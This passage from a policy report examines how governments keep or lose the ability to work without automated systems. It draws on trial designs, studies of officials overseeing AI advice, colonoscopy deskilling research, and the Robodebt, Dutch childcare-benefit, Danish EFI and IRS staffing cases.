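An ordinary trial would end after year two and show a gain of 400 bills (900 − 500). After the withdrawal, the offices that lose the system produce 550 fewer bills than those that keep it (900 − 350), which measures how much they depend on it. They also produce 150 fewer than the offices that never had it (500 − 350), although both now work by hand. This difference is the loss of retained capacity. Measuring it requires the offices that never had the system, because a large drop after withdrawal could just mean that the system had been very good. If the offices that lost it had produced 600 bills instead of 350, using it would have made them better at working by hand, perhaps because it had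 left them with cleaner records.

The number of offices depends on how much they differ from each other. A standard formula for the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

where s is the standard deviation of output between offices and d is the difference the researchers want to be able to detect. The 2.8 gives them an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. If s is 200 bills and d is 150, then n = 2 × (560 ÷ 150)², or about 28. A ministry with only ten offices could not measure a loss of this size reliably, but it could still learn which tasks its staff were no longer able to do.

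The lottery has to include every office that uses the system, because if managers can volunteer, the ones who expect to cope without it will come forward. The ministry should also let the offices make staffing decisions as they normally would during the two years. If it told them at the start exactly when they would lose the system, a careful manager would keep some valuers until then, and the trial would measure an office that had prepared for the withdrawal. If possible, researchers could give some offices a month's notice and others none, though comparing the two groups would require more offices.

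A three-month trial without the system is a compromise. In the first week staff will be looking for old forms and passwords, so a short trial would mostly measure confusion. A longer one would show whether output recovers as staff relearn the work. But staff who know the system is coming back may postpone difficult cases, so researchers should follow the offices for some months afterwards and count the backlog.

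The trial needs to measure more than the number of bills. Valuers from elsewhere could recheck a sample without knowing which office issued each bill, and record how far off each one was. They should report results for unusual premises, such as those with shared courtyards, separately. The trial should also report output per official alongside output per office. If an office produces less only because it has fewer valuers, the ministry can hire more, but if each valuer also does less, it has to train them. Halfway through, the ministry could send every office the same change in the law, such as the exemption for bakeries, and count the days until each office issues its first correct bill.

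A ministry might object that the experiment deliberately gives some taxpayers a worse service. It can limit the harm by leaving the system running in the background, where the district's staff can't see it. If a case is about to miss a legal deadline, a manager could release the system's answer, and the researchers would count the case as one the office could not finish. This may not be enough for welfare claims, because a family can't wait three months for food money. Welfare officials could instead work through copies of closed claims. That would test whether they still know how to decide a claim, but not whether they could decide 10,000 in a month.

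Madina could run a cheaper version because it already divides the tax year into six-week campaigns and assigns collectors to areas at random. In one campaign, it could take tablets away from half of the collectors who were used to them and compare those collectors with others who had never had one. With so few people, the comparison would detect only a large difference. After years of using tablets, the first group might collect less because they had forgotten how to find a house from a landmark, or more because they had learned that visiting the same owner twice brings in more tax.

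## Studies of officials who check AI recommendations

A ministry that won't switch its AI system off for three months may say it doesn't need to because an official still makes the final decision. Laws often rely on human review too. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, and its AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems. But the government keeps very little of its retained capacity if the official only signs. It keeps a good part if she really checks each case, since she can find the system's mistakes and may still know how to decide a case without it.

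An official who checks AI recommendations could fail in several ways. Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. An official with this bias might approve a bill for a shared courtyard even though the file contains a plan showing that three shops use it. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prejudices. The same official might accept a high risk score for an immigrant's shop but question an identical score for her cousin's. Algorithm aversion means rejecting good advice because a machine gave it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews earlier research on these errors. That research suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on a system, and that having to answer for a decision makes them rely on it less.

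### Predictions about teachers

A series of experiments in the Netherlands tested for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and a second experiment gave the same result.

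The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the country's childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade.

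In studies that found no automation bias, people resisted bad advice about as well from a machine as from an expert, but they may still have often followed it from both. That is somewhat reassuring for a tax office, which would otherwise rely on advice from colleagues, although one algorithm may advise every office and so could repeat the same error in all of them.

### Recruiters and lenders

In a larger experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave professionals advice from a discriminatory AI system and told them it was discriminatory. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports results for 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

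The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. They also received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details which applicants would be in the top 30 per cent at each task. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" models left them out.

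In the summer of 2023, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from a generic model, advice from a fair model or no advice. Professionals earned more when the applicants they chose had done better.

| Advice | Choices by gender | Choices by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No bias against men | Still favoured Germans |
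| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic models strongly favoured men, and they turned a bias in favour of women into a bias against them. The professionals were as likely to follow these models as the fair ones. Human oversight therefore failed at the task the law gives it, even though the overseers had the advantage of knowing what was wrong with the advice.

The overseers didn't follow any of the models closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model's recommendation, but those with AI earned no more than those without it. EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission blog, reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that oversight alone was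 insufficient to prevent discrimination. Both descriptions fit the data, because the advice had a small effect on each choice but pushed every choice in the same direction, and nobody corrected for it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. That would be selective adherence, but another result is hard to reconcile with it. They had asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected choices just as much without AI as with it. If the professionals had followed the advice selectively, their preferences should have had more effect with AI. It seems more likely that they brought their own biases and the generic AI added another.

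In interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they represented their employer's view and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override an AI system, and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right. The lack of feedback may be the most serious of these problems for a tax office, because an official can't learn to recognise a bad valuation if nobody tells her which of the bills she approved were later overturned.

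The participants were not public officials, and they judged strangers on artificial tasks. The AI gave its advice as grades for each characteristic, whereas a language model can write two paragraphs of reasons for a tax bill. Those reasons might persuade an official who would have ignored a grade, but they might also give her something to check against the file.

### Oversight as an excuse

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people are generally unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. In his view, the main problem is that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without correcting them, and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

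Suppose critics warn that a valuation model overcharges small shops. The ministry replies that an official will review every bill, and parliament approves the purchase of the model. The official signs nearly every bill, so small shops are still overcharged. When a newspaper finds out, the supplier says its model only gave advice, and the ministry blames the official. Without the promise of review, the ministry might have had to fix the model before parliament approved it.

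Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process.

The best evidence against his first step comes from real officials. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined decisions at an American hotline for reports of child abuse, where a tool sometimes displayed a wrong risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They presumably had information the tool lacked, since they knew what the caller had said. An official who sees only the AI system's summary of a tax appeal has no such advantage. This suggests giving her the original documents, or a telephone call with the shopkeeper, before she sees the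 draft decision.

Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy, which it treats as part of fairness, as well as to correcting bias. A shopkeeper who is about to lose her business may reasonably want a person to hear her case, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good argument for having an official talk to her, but a much weaker one for having an official sign 200 bills a day without meeting anyone.

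Neither reply refutes Green's proposal, because it doesn't remove people from decisions. The hotline's record is the sort of evidence he wants agencies to produce. Whether a government may adopt a system before it has such evidence is still in dispute, and the answer depends a lot on how bad the existing service is. If appeals already take two years, waiting for a trial of the oversight procedure also does harm.

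### Five minutes a case

The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers "are on a tight schedule". A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how much the schedule matters.

An official works 420 minutes a day and reviews draft decisions on shop-tax appeals, of which 5 per cent are wrong. With 20 minutes for a case, she can read the whole file and catches 80 per cent of the wrong drafts. It takes her five minutes just to open the file and read the draft, so with five minutes she catches none. Between these two points, her success rises steadily with time:

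minutes per case = 420 ÷ cases per day

share of wrong drafts caught = 80% × (minutes per case − 5) ÷ 15

| Cases per day | Minutes per case | Wrong drafts per day | Share caught | Wrong decisions sent out per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20 | 1.05 | 80% | 0.21 |
| 42 | 10 | 2.1 | 27% | 1.54 |
| 60 | 7 | 3 | 11% | 2.68 |
| 84 | 5 | 4.2 | 0% | 4.2 |

Doubling an official's caseload from 21 to 42 cases a day cuts the share of wrong recommendations she catches by two-thirds. At 84 cases a day, her signature is no longer a check, and there are 20 times as many wrong decisions as at 21.

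Suppose the ministry has 40,000 appeals a year and three officials, who each work 220 days. If they review every draft, they have about seven minutes for each and catch roughly 200 of the 2,000 wrong ones. If they spend 20 minutes each on a random third of the drafts and let the rest go out unread, they catch about 550. They also learn how often the system is wrong, which the ministry needs to know to decide whether to keep it. A rule that a person must approve every decision would forbid the better arrangement. Giving every draft 20 minutes would require nine officials.

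Reviewers also spoil correct drafts, as the recruiters and lenders did when they overrode good advice. If the official has 20 minutes per case and wrongly changes 2 per cent of the correct drafts, her review does more good than harm only while

0.8 × e > 0.02 × (1 − e)

where e is the share of drafts that are wrong. This holds while e is above about 2.4 per cent. If the system improves until only 1 per cent of its drafts are wrong, she adds more errors than she removes. She might still be worth having if the errors she catches are much worse than the ones she makes, for example if she stops a bailiff from going to the wrong shop.

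A ministry can measure the share of errors that officials catch instead of assuming it is 80 per cent. It can add drafts with deliberate mistakes to the queue, count how many the officials stop, and withdraw the others before they reach a shopkeeper. It would have to repeat the test every year or so, because an official who catches 80 per cent of errors when the system is new may catch fewer after five years of reading its drafts.

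### Polyps with and without AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by working with AI concerns doctors. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the day, so the doctors still did about half their examinations without it.

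The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

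Several things besides lost skill could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

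The study's figures give some support to these doubts. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the AI helped at all, something else was probably lowering detection on days with and without it, perhaps the pace of work, the mix of patients, or carelessness that carried over from one day to the next. The fall was also largest at the centre with the highest starting rate, where one would expect some decline by chance. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, although these were rare.

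*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A later trial in Norway comes closer to the withdrawal experiment that a tax ministry would need. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

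| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

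The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any harm may fade once people work unaided again. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a real loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. It also had no comparison group that never used AI, and the inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which might have hidden some damage.

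In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that when a tool takes over part of a task, doctors reallocate their skills, practising that part less and paying more attention to others. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is missing or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with the system off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

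Tax officials might lose less skill than these doctors, because a valuer can consult a manual and take an extra hour over a difficult shop, while a doctor has to notice a polyp as it passes. But they might lose more if they only review drafts, since the Polish doctors still did half of their work unaided. Recruits are a separate worry because a valuer who joins after automation may never have valued a shop, whereas the Norwegian beginners had each performed at least 100 examinations before the trial.

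The tax ministry could adapt the doctors' remedy by having officials decide a random tenth of its 40,000 appeals from the original documents before seeing the AI system's draft. At 40 minutes each, these 4,000 appeals would take less than the full working time of two officials. The officials who decide them would stay in practice, and whenever they disagreed with the draft, they would find either a mistake of their own or one of the system's.

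## Public inquiries and audits of automated programmes

If a ministry's officials decided a tenth of its appeals without the automated system, they would probably notice a bad system within months. Several governments without such a check learned of the faults years later, from courts, newspapers or auditors. Investigators in the inquiries that followed could make officials hand over their emails and explain them, which experimenters can't do. Their reports show how an office can stop checking its own decisions, and how hard it is to correct those decisions afterwards.

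The failures are of two kinds. In Australia and the Netherlands, the state effectively enforced wrong decisions, often against people who owed little or nothing. In Denmark, the state lost the ability to enforce many debts that people owed. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has not clearly failed in either way, but it lost more than a quarter of its staff in a year while counting on automation to make up for part of the loss.

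### The average fortnight

An Australian on benefits reports her earnings every fortnight, and her benefit for that fortnight depends on them. Her employer reports her earnings to the tax office for a longer period, often the whole year. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of figures. A mismatch could mean fraud, a mistake or nothing, so a compliance officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if that didn't settle it, require the employer to give details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

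Robodebt replaced most of this work with a calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how it worked and why it lasted. The overview of its findings, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, describes the steps. The department wrote to the recipient and told her to explain the discrepancy online. If she didn't reply, or confirmed her employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. For each fortnight in which the average was more than she could earn without losing benefit, it recorded an overpayment.

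An invented example shows how this creates a false debt. A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year (13 fortnights), then stops work to study. For the next 13 fortnights she correctly reports no earnings and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefit. Suppose the rules let her earn A$100 a fortnight freely and cut her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above that.

average income = A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

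supposed overpayment = 0.5 × (A$500 − A$100) = A$200 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × A$200 = A$2,600

With the department's 10 per cent penalty, she gets a demand for A$2,860, although she owes nothing. If she had earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year and declared none of it, her employer would have reported the same A$13,000, and the A$2,600 debt would have been real. Nobody could distinguish the honest student from the dishonest one without finding out when she worked. An expert who reported to the commission pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

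Officials knew about the problems with averaging before the scheme began. In 2014 the department found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from those its staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General’s Department’s *Summary of the report*. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it should have stopped anyone from using averages alone. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services also warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that reached Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging, and stated falsely that nothing would change in how officials assessed income.

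Automation appealed to the department because it wanted to review 866,857 discrepancies from three past years, which would have taken its officers 43 years at the old rate. It expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, provided that staff did almost none of the review work. It therefore left its compliance telephone number off the letters and made recipients prove their earnings from up to five years earlier, though its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through it.

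### Three years to stop

The department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and by Christmas the newspapers had published many reports about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. One report concerned a young man's suicide. The commission concluded that it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but the government kept using averages until November 2019.

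Several outside checks failed to stop averaging in the meantime. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal, accepted the departments' assurances that it was, and reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts on the information available. Ministers then cited his report in reply to critics. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The department corrected those individual cases but went on averaging, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. A law firm advised in a draft of August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked for a final version or acted on the draft. Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, and in September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior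 legal adviser, told the government that it could not defend the practice.

The government could therefore check Robodebt, in the sense that its staff had done so and got a clear answer. But no one had both the authority and the wish to act on it. Even a ministry with excellent auditors could fail the second test of retained capacity in the same way.

Repaying and compensating people has taken much longer than the scheme ran. In 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion of debts. It also settled a class action, which paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The law firm Gordon Legal appealed that settlement in 2024, and the Federal Court approved a new one on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The new settlement provides another A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5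 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The New Daily (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, who would get A$3,800 each on average. Those who accept a fixed payment should have it by March 2027. Payments to those who want an individual assessment are due to start in mid-2028, nearly 12 years after the scheme's full launch.

The commission put the Commonwealth's costs, including implementing and administering the scheme, at A$971 million, a figure that the minister responsible read out from its report (Shorten, in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*). With the refunds and both settlements, the total is nearly A$2.4 billion. The refunds only returned money the government had taken, so the loss to the treasury is closer to A$1.6 billion, less whatever valid debts the scheme recovered. The scheme also saved little labour, because the online system worked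 so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

### A small mistake and a full repayment

In the Netherlands, officials remained involved throughout. The state pays parents an allowance that covers part of the cost of childcare. The tax authority used a risk-classification model to choose which applications to examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy. A civil servant then checked the parents it had selected.

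The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. On average, parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as those of Dutch descent to face supervisory action, and the gap was wider for some kinds of check, as NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports. A model trained on the results of checks can make such a gap look justified. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and both make mistakes in 10 per cent of applications. If officials check 200 families in the first group and 100 in the second, they will find about 20 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. If developers then train the model on the number of mistakes found, without allowing for the number of checks, the first group will seem twice as risky and officials will keep checking it more.

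The selection would have done less harm if the consequences had been milder. From 2012, the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, and stopped their allowance without giving reasons (NL Times, *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal*, 2020). If a couple had a childcare bill of €10,000 and an allowance of €8,000, they would owe the remaining €2,000. If they paid only €1,900, a proportionate rule might reclaim 5 per cent of the allowance, or €400, because they paid 5 per cent too little. Under the strict approach, they could have to repay all €8,000.

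The authority told one couple to repay all the childcare money they had received, at €1,500 a month, which was more than the mother earned. Penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took the couple's two daughters into care, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). An official who had read the whole file carefully would have reached the same result if she applied the rule strictly, so automation bias doesn't explain the demand. The missing check was her discretion to ask whether the sum was reasonable for the mistake.

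Parents' lawyers, reporters and a few members of parliament pursued the affair for years. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had done many parents "unprecedented injustice". Another committee, from the Dutch House of Representatives, widened the inquiry to the state's fraud policy as a whole and published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024). It found that cabinet and parliament had failed, that agencies had acted unlawfully and that the courts had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). The committee blamed a political climate so harsh that hardly anyone noticed the damage. A better model might have spread the damage more evenly, but it would not have changed that climate.

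The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, but compensation has been far harder to administer than the original demands. An official could produce a demand for €8,000 from one file. To reverse it ten years later, somebody has to establish what the parents paid, which penalties followed, whether they lost a house or a job, and how much of this the demand caused. Money can't repair some of the harm. The courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, although the debts won't have been the cause in every case. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help, 30 of them had extended visiting rights, and in 23 cases the children had returned home.

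### Debts that nobody could collect

Denmark's tax agency, SKAT, planned to collect debts to the public sector through a single system called EFI (Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem, "one common collection system"). These debts ranged from unpaid tax and police fines to kindergarten bills. The government counted on EFI to save labour, but the system was late. A minister conceded in a statement published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, that arrears had kept rising and the expected savings had not been achieved because of the delay. According to another Folketinget document, the 2012 budget had to add 260 full-time posts for assessing and collecting tax from businesses, partly for the same reason.

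SKAT, Denmark's tax authority, put the first part of its automated debt collection system, EFI, into use in September 2013. *SKATs forvaltning af restancer*, a report by the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, records considerable problems that year, along with rising arrears and uncertainty about the total owed. The auditors opened their investigation on their own initiative in June 2014, after noticing the trouble in the state's accounts. Australia's Robodebt scheme had produced no such warning, because its false debts looked like savings until somebody challenged them.

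A public debt lapses if the authorities fail to act on it in time. SKAT, the Danish tax authority, admitted that about DKK 1.3 billion had lapsed unintentionally in 2014, including nearly DKK 900 million in unpaid tax, according to the Danish news service DKNYT. In 2015 it emerged that EFI, SKAT's automated debt collection system, had also collected money unlawfully, and the government scrapped it. EFI first enforced invalid claims, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did, and then left the state unable to enforce many valid ones.

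Switching EFI off did not restore the earlier position, because the system had damaged the records. A paper from DTS, a union for tax staff, describes errors both in the data that creditors had supplied and in EFI itself, so nobody could be sure which claims still had legal force. If 5 debts in every 100 have lapsed and the collector doesn't know which, she can't lawfully pursue any of the 100 until she has checked them. Checking a million debts at half an hour each would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 310 people.

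SKAT sorted the debts partly by hand and partly with a software filter that it developed with the government's lawyers. Rigsrevisionen reported that after September 2015 SKAT collected only debts that had not lapsed, and that by the end of May 2017 it had 1,027 employees on the work, more than in 2015. EFI was still closing down at that point. Denmark later moved collection to a new agency with a new system, but it could not recover debts that had already lapsed.

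The state claimed DKK 692 million from KMD, the company that had supplied EFI, and settled for 200 million including VAT. The settlement equals about 15 per cent of the debts that lapsed in 2014 alone, though many of those debtors might never have paid. According to DKNYT, KMD was to pay half in cash and give the rest as discounts on other contracts, so the state had to keep buying from KMD to get its full compensation. The ministry was also partly to blame. The auditors whom parliament appoints to examine the public accounts found that it had supervised SKAT too loosely in 2013 and 2014, after deciding that closer supervision was necessary (Rigsrevisionen, *Beretning til Statsrevisorerne om Skatteministeriets økonomistyring*, 2015).

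### Fewer tax officials and a good season

The Treasury inspector general for tax administration, who audits the IRS, found that the agency lost 31,273 employees between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30 per cent of its workforce, and hired about 2,000 people to fill some of the gaps (Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined how the losses affected the agency's use of AI (The Washington Times, 2026). The losses in the table cover slightly different periods.

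| Staff | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Whole agency, after new hiring | 28% |
| Revenue agents, who audit businesses and individuals | 33% (3,864 people) |
| Tax examiners | 32% (5,001 people) |
| Technology staff | 16% (8,504 to 7,135 people) |
| Procurement office, which handles contracts for AI | 40% |

FedScoop reported the inspector general's figures for technology staff. The GAO also found that the research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and that the chief technology officer had suspended 10 of 11 projects after half the team left. The cuts thus removed many of the people who could have built or supervised systems to replace the other lost staff.

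The IRS's main project for softening its staff losses was the Zero Paper Initiative, which scans paper returns and processes them digitally. The inspector general reported that it was already behind schedule (Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts*). In January 2026, the deputy inspector general for audit warned the agency about the coming filing season. Tengesdal (2026) noted in *The Internal Revenue Service's Readiness for the 2026 Filing Season* that the cuts had returned staffing to its October 2021 level. More than 2 million items were waiting in December 2025, half a million more than a year earlier, according to FEDmanager's *Staffing Shortfalls May Strain IRS Service in 2026, Reports Warn*. The GAO cited an internal IRS report from the same month, in which managers named staffing gaps and new tax laws as the biggest risks to the season, but also found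 that the agency had reversed some of its losses (Government Executive's *Watchdog warns of challenges as IRS handles first tax season* (2026)).

The season then went rather well. In January, Erin Collins, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers, had also expected trouble, PBS reported. By the middle of the year she could write that the IRS had "performed better than expected in most respects". Nearly all taxpayers filed successfully and got their refunds without much delay, although callers waited longer than usual, according to NOTUS's *2026 Tax Season ‘Largely Successful’ Despite DOGE Cuts, Watchdog Finds*. The backlog rose from 1.9 million items to 2.4 million by the end of February, but backlogs generally rise at that time of year.

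This is evidence that the agency could handle routine work with far fewer people. But processing returns is the part of its work that depends least on expert staff. Taxpayers filed 99 per cent of returns electronically, and employers had already reported most wages. Auditing a business depends more on expert staff, and failing to start an audit in 2026 does not affect that year's refunds.

How far AI could replace the missing auditors depends on which part of an audit it does. Suppose 100 revenue agents spend 10 per cent of their time choosing returns and 90 per cent examining them. If 33 leave and a model takes over all the choosing, the other 67 can examine returns full-time and complete 74 per cent as many examinations as before (67 ÷ 90). To restore the earlier number, software would also have to cut the time for each examination by about a quarter. That seems possible for document-heavy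 audits, but the IRS has fewer people to do the necessary work of adapting the software to its cases and checking the results.

### Stopping a system and surviving without it

When a government is enforcing wrong decisions through an automated system, it should switch the system off quickly, because each month of delay creates more victims. But if it can no longer enforce anything without the system, switching it off stops enforcement altogether. Denmark had to stop EFI because it was collecting debts unlawfully, and was then short of usable records and staff.

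The usual measures of state capacity reveal the failures in Australia and Denmark at different times. Robodebt's false debts brought in money, so an economist who looked only at receipts might have thought that Australia was getting better at enforcing its rules. By Lindvall and Teorell's definition, the state had become less capable, because the policy was to recover real overpayments and the scheme often collected money that people did not owe. Denmark's uncollected debts reduced its receipts, so the loss appeared in its accounts fairly soon, and its auditors could investigate without waiting for victims to organise.

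The table applies the three tests to each programme.

| Programme | Could staff carry on without it? | Could they check it? | Could they change or replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Partly: officers had reviewed 20,000 files a year by hand | Yes, but senior officials disregarded the results | Yes, but they took almost three years to stop averaging |
| Dutch risk model | Yes: officials could select files in other ways | Poorly at the time, since parents got no reasons; researchers later analysed the applications | Yes, but repayment rules mattered as much as the model |
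| EFI | Only for debts they could show were still valid | Poorly, because errors had spread through the records | Not by repair: the state scrapped it and built another system |
| IRS automation | Mostly, for routine returns; less so for audits | Less well than before, after losing AI specialists | Less well than before, with 10 of 11 projects suspended |

Robodebt scores better than EFI on these tests, although it did more harm to the people it affected. The tests measure retained capacity, which is what a government can still do, and Australia could have stopped the programme at any time. They would need to be paired with a question about who can force a government to use the capacity it has, as two welfare recipients and their lawyers did in Australia.

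### From fixed rules to AI agents

Robodebt and EFI were rule-based. The Royal Commission said Robodebt's automation had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The Dutch model scored applications and is usually described as self-learning, which makes it a predictive model. The IRS uses a mixture, since software that reads scanned handwriting normally learns from examples, while later steps can run on fixed rules. None of the four programmes depended on AI agents, so their evidence about agents is only indirect.

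Of Robodebt's features, speed carries over most directly to AI. A department that could review 20,000 files a year by hand was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. An AI agent could match that rate and add two persuasive paragraphs to each letter about how it had calculated the debt. Robodebt's notices gave no explanation, so people could at least see that something was missing.

The department averaged incomes because it had nobody to collect 866,857 people's actual earnings. An AI agent might have removed that excuse. It could have written to each employer, read the payslips in whatever form they arrived, noticed that the student had worked for only half the year, and passed the cases it couldn't settle to an officer. But it would still have needed a lawful instruction for cases where no payslips arrived, and officials who were willing to disguise averaging from Cabinet could have given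 it the same rule.

Errors are also harder to find in newer systems. Anyone with a calculator, a year's payslips and the statute could show that a Robodebt calculation was wrong, yet the scheme still took three years to stop. The commission recommended that departments publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. This would have quickly exposed Robodebt's error. It would help less with a predictive model, because experts can't tell from its millions of numerical settings whom it will select. They would need to run test cases through the model, such as pairs of applications that differ only in the parents' nationality.

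Denmark's experience matters for any kind of AI, because a more capable system would have worked with the same faulty records. It might have detected some of the errors, such as a debt due before the debtor was born. It might also have filled gaps with plausible guesses, making it even harder for SKAT to tell which claims were valid.

### Programmes that nobody investigates

Inquiries study failures, so it would be a mistake to estimate from them how often automation fails, or even what makes it fail. Suppose 10 failed programmes have led to inquiries, and in 8 of them the agency had removed staff in advance. Staff cuts would be associated with failure if agencies had also made them in only 10 per cent of successful programmes, but not if they had made them in 80 per cent. An inquiry into one disaster can't establish which figure is right.

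Inquiries can also miss failures because, as Niu argues, some stay hidden. An inquiry's method also influences its findings. Lawyers with the power to question witnesses are good at discovering who misled whom, but are less well placed to determine how many debts would have been wrong under the old manual reviews.

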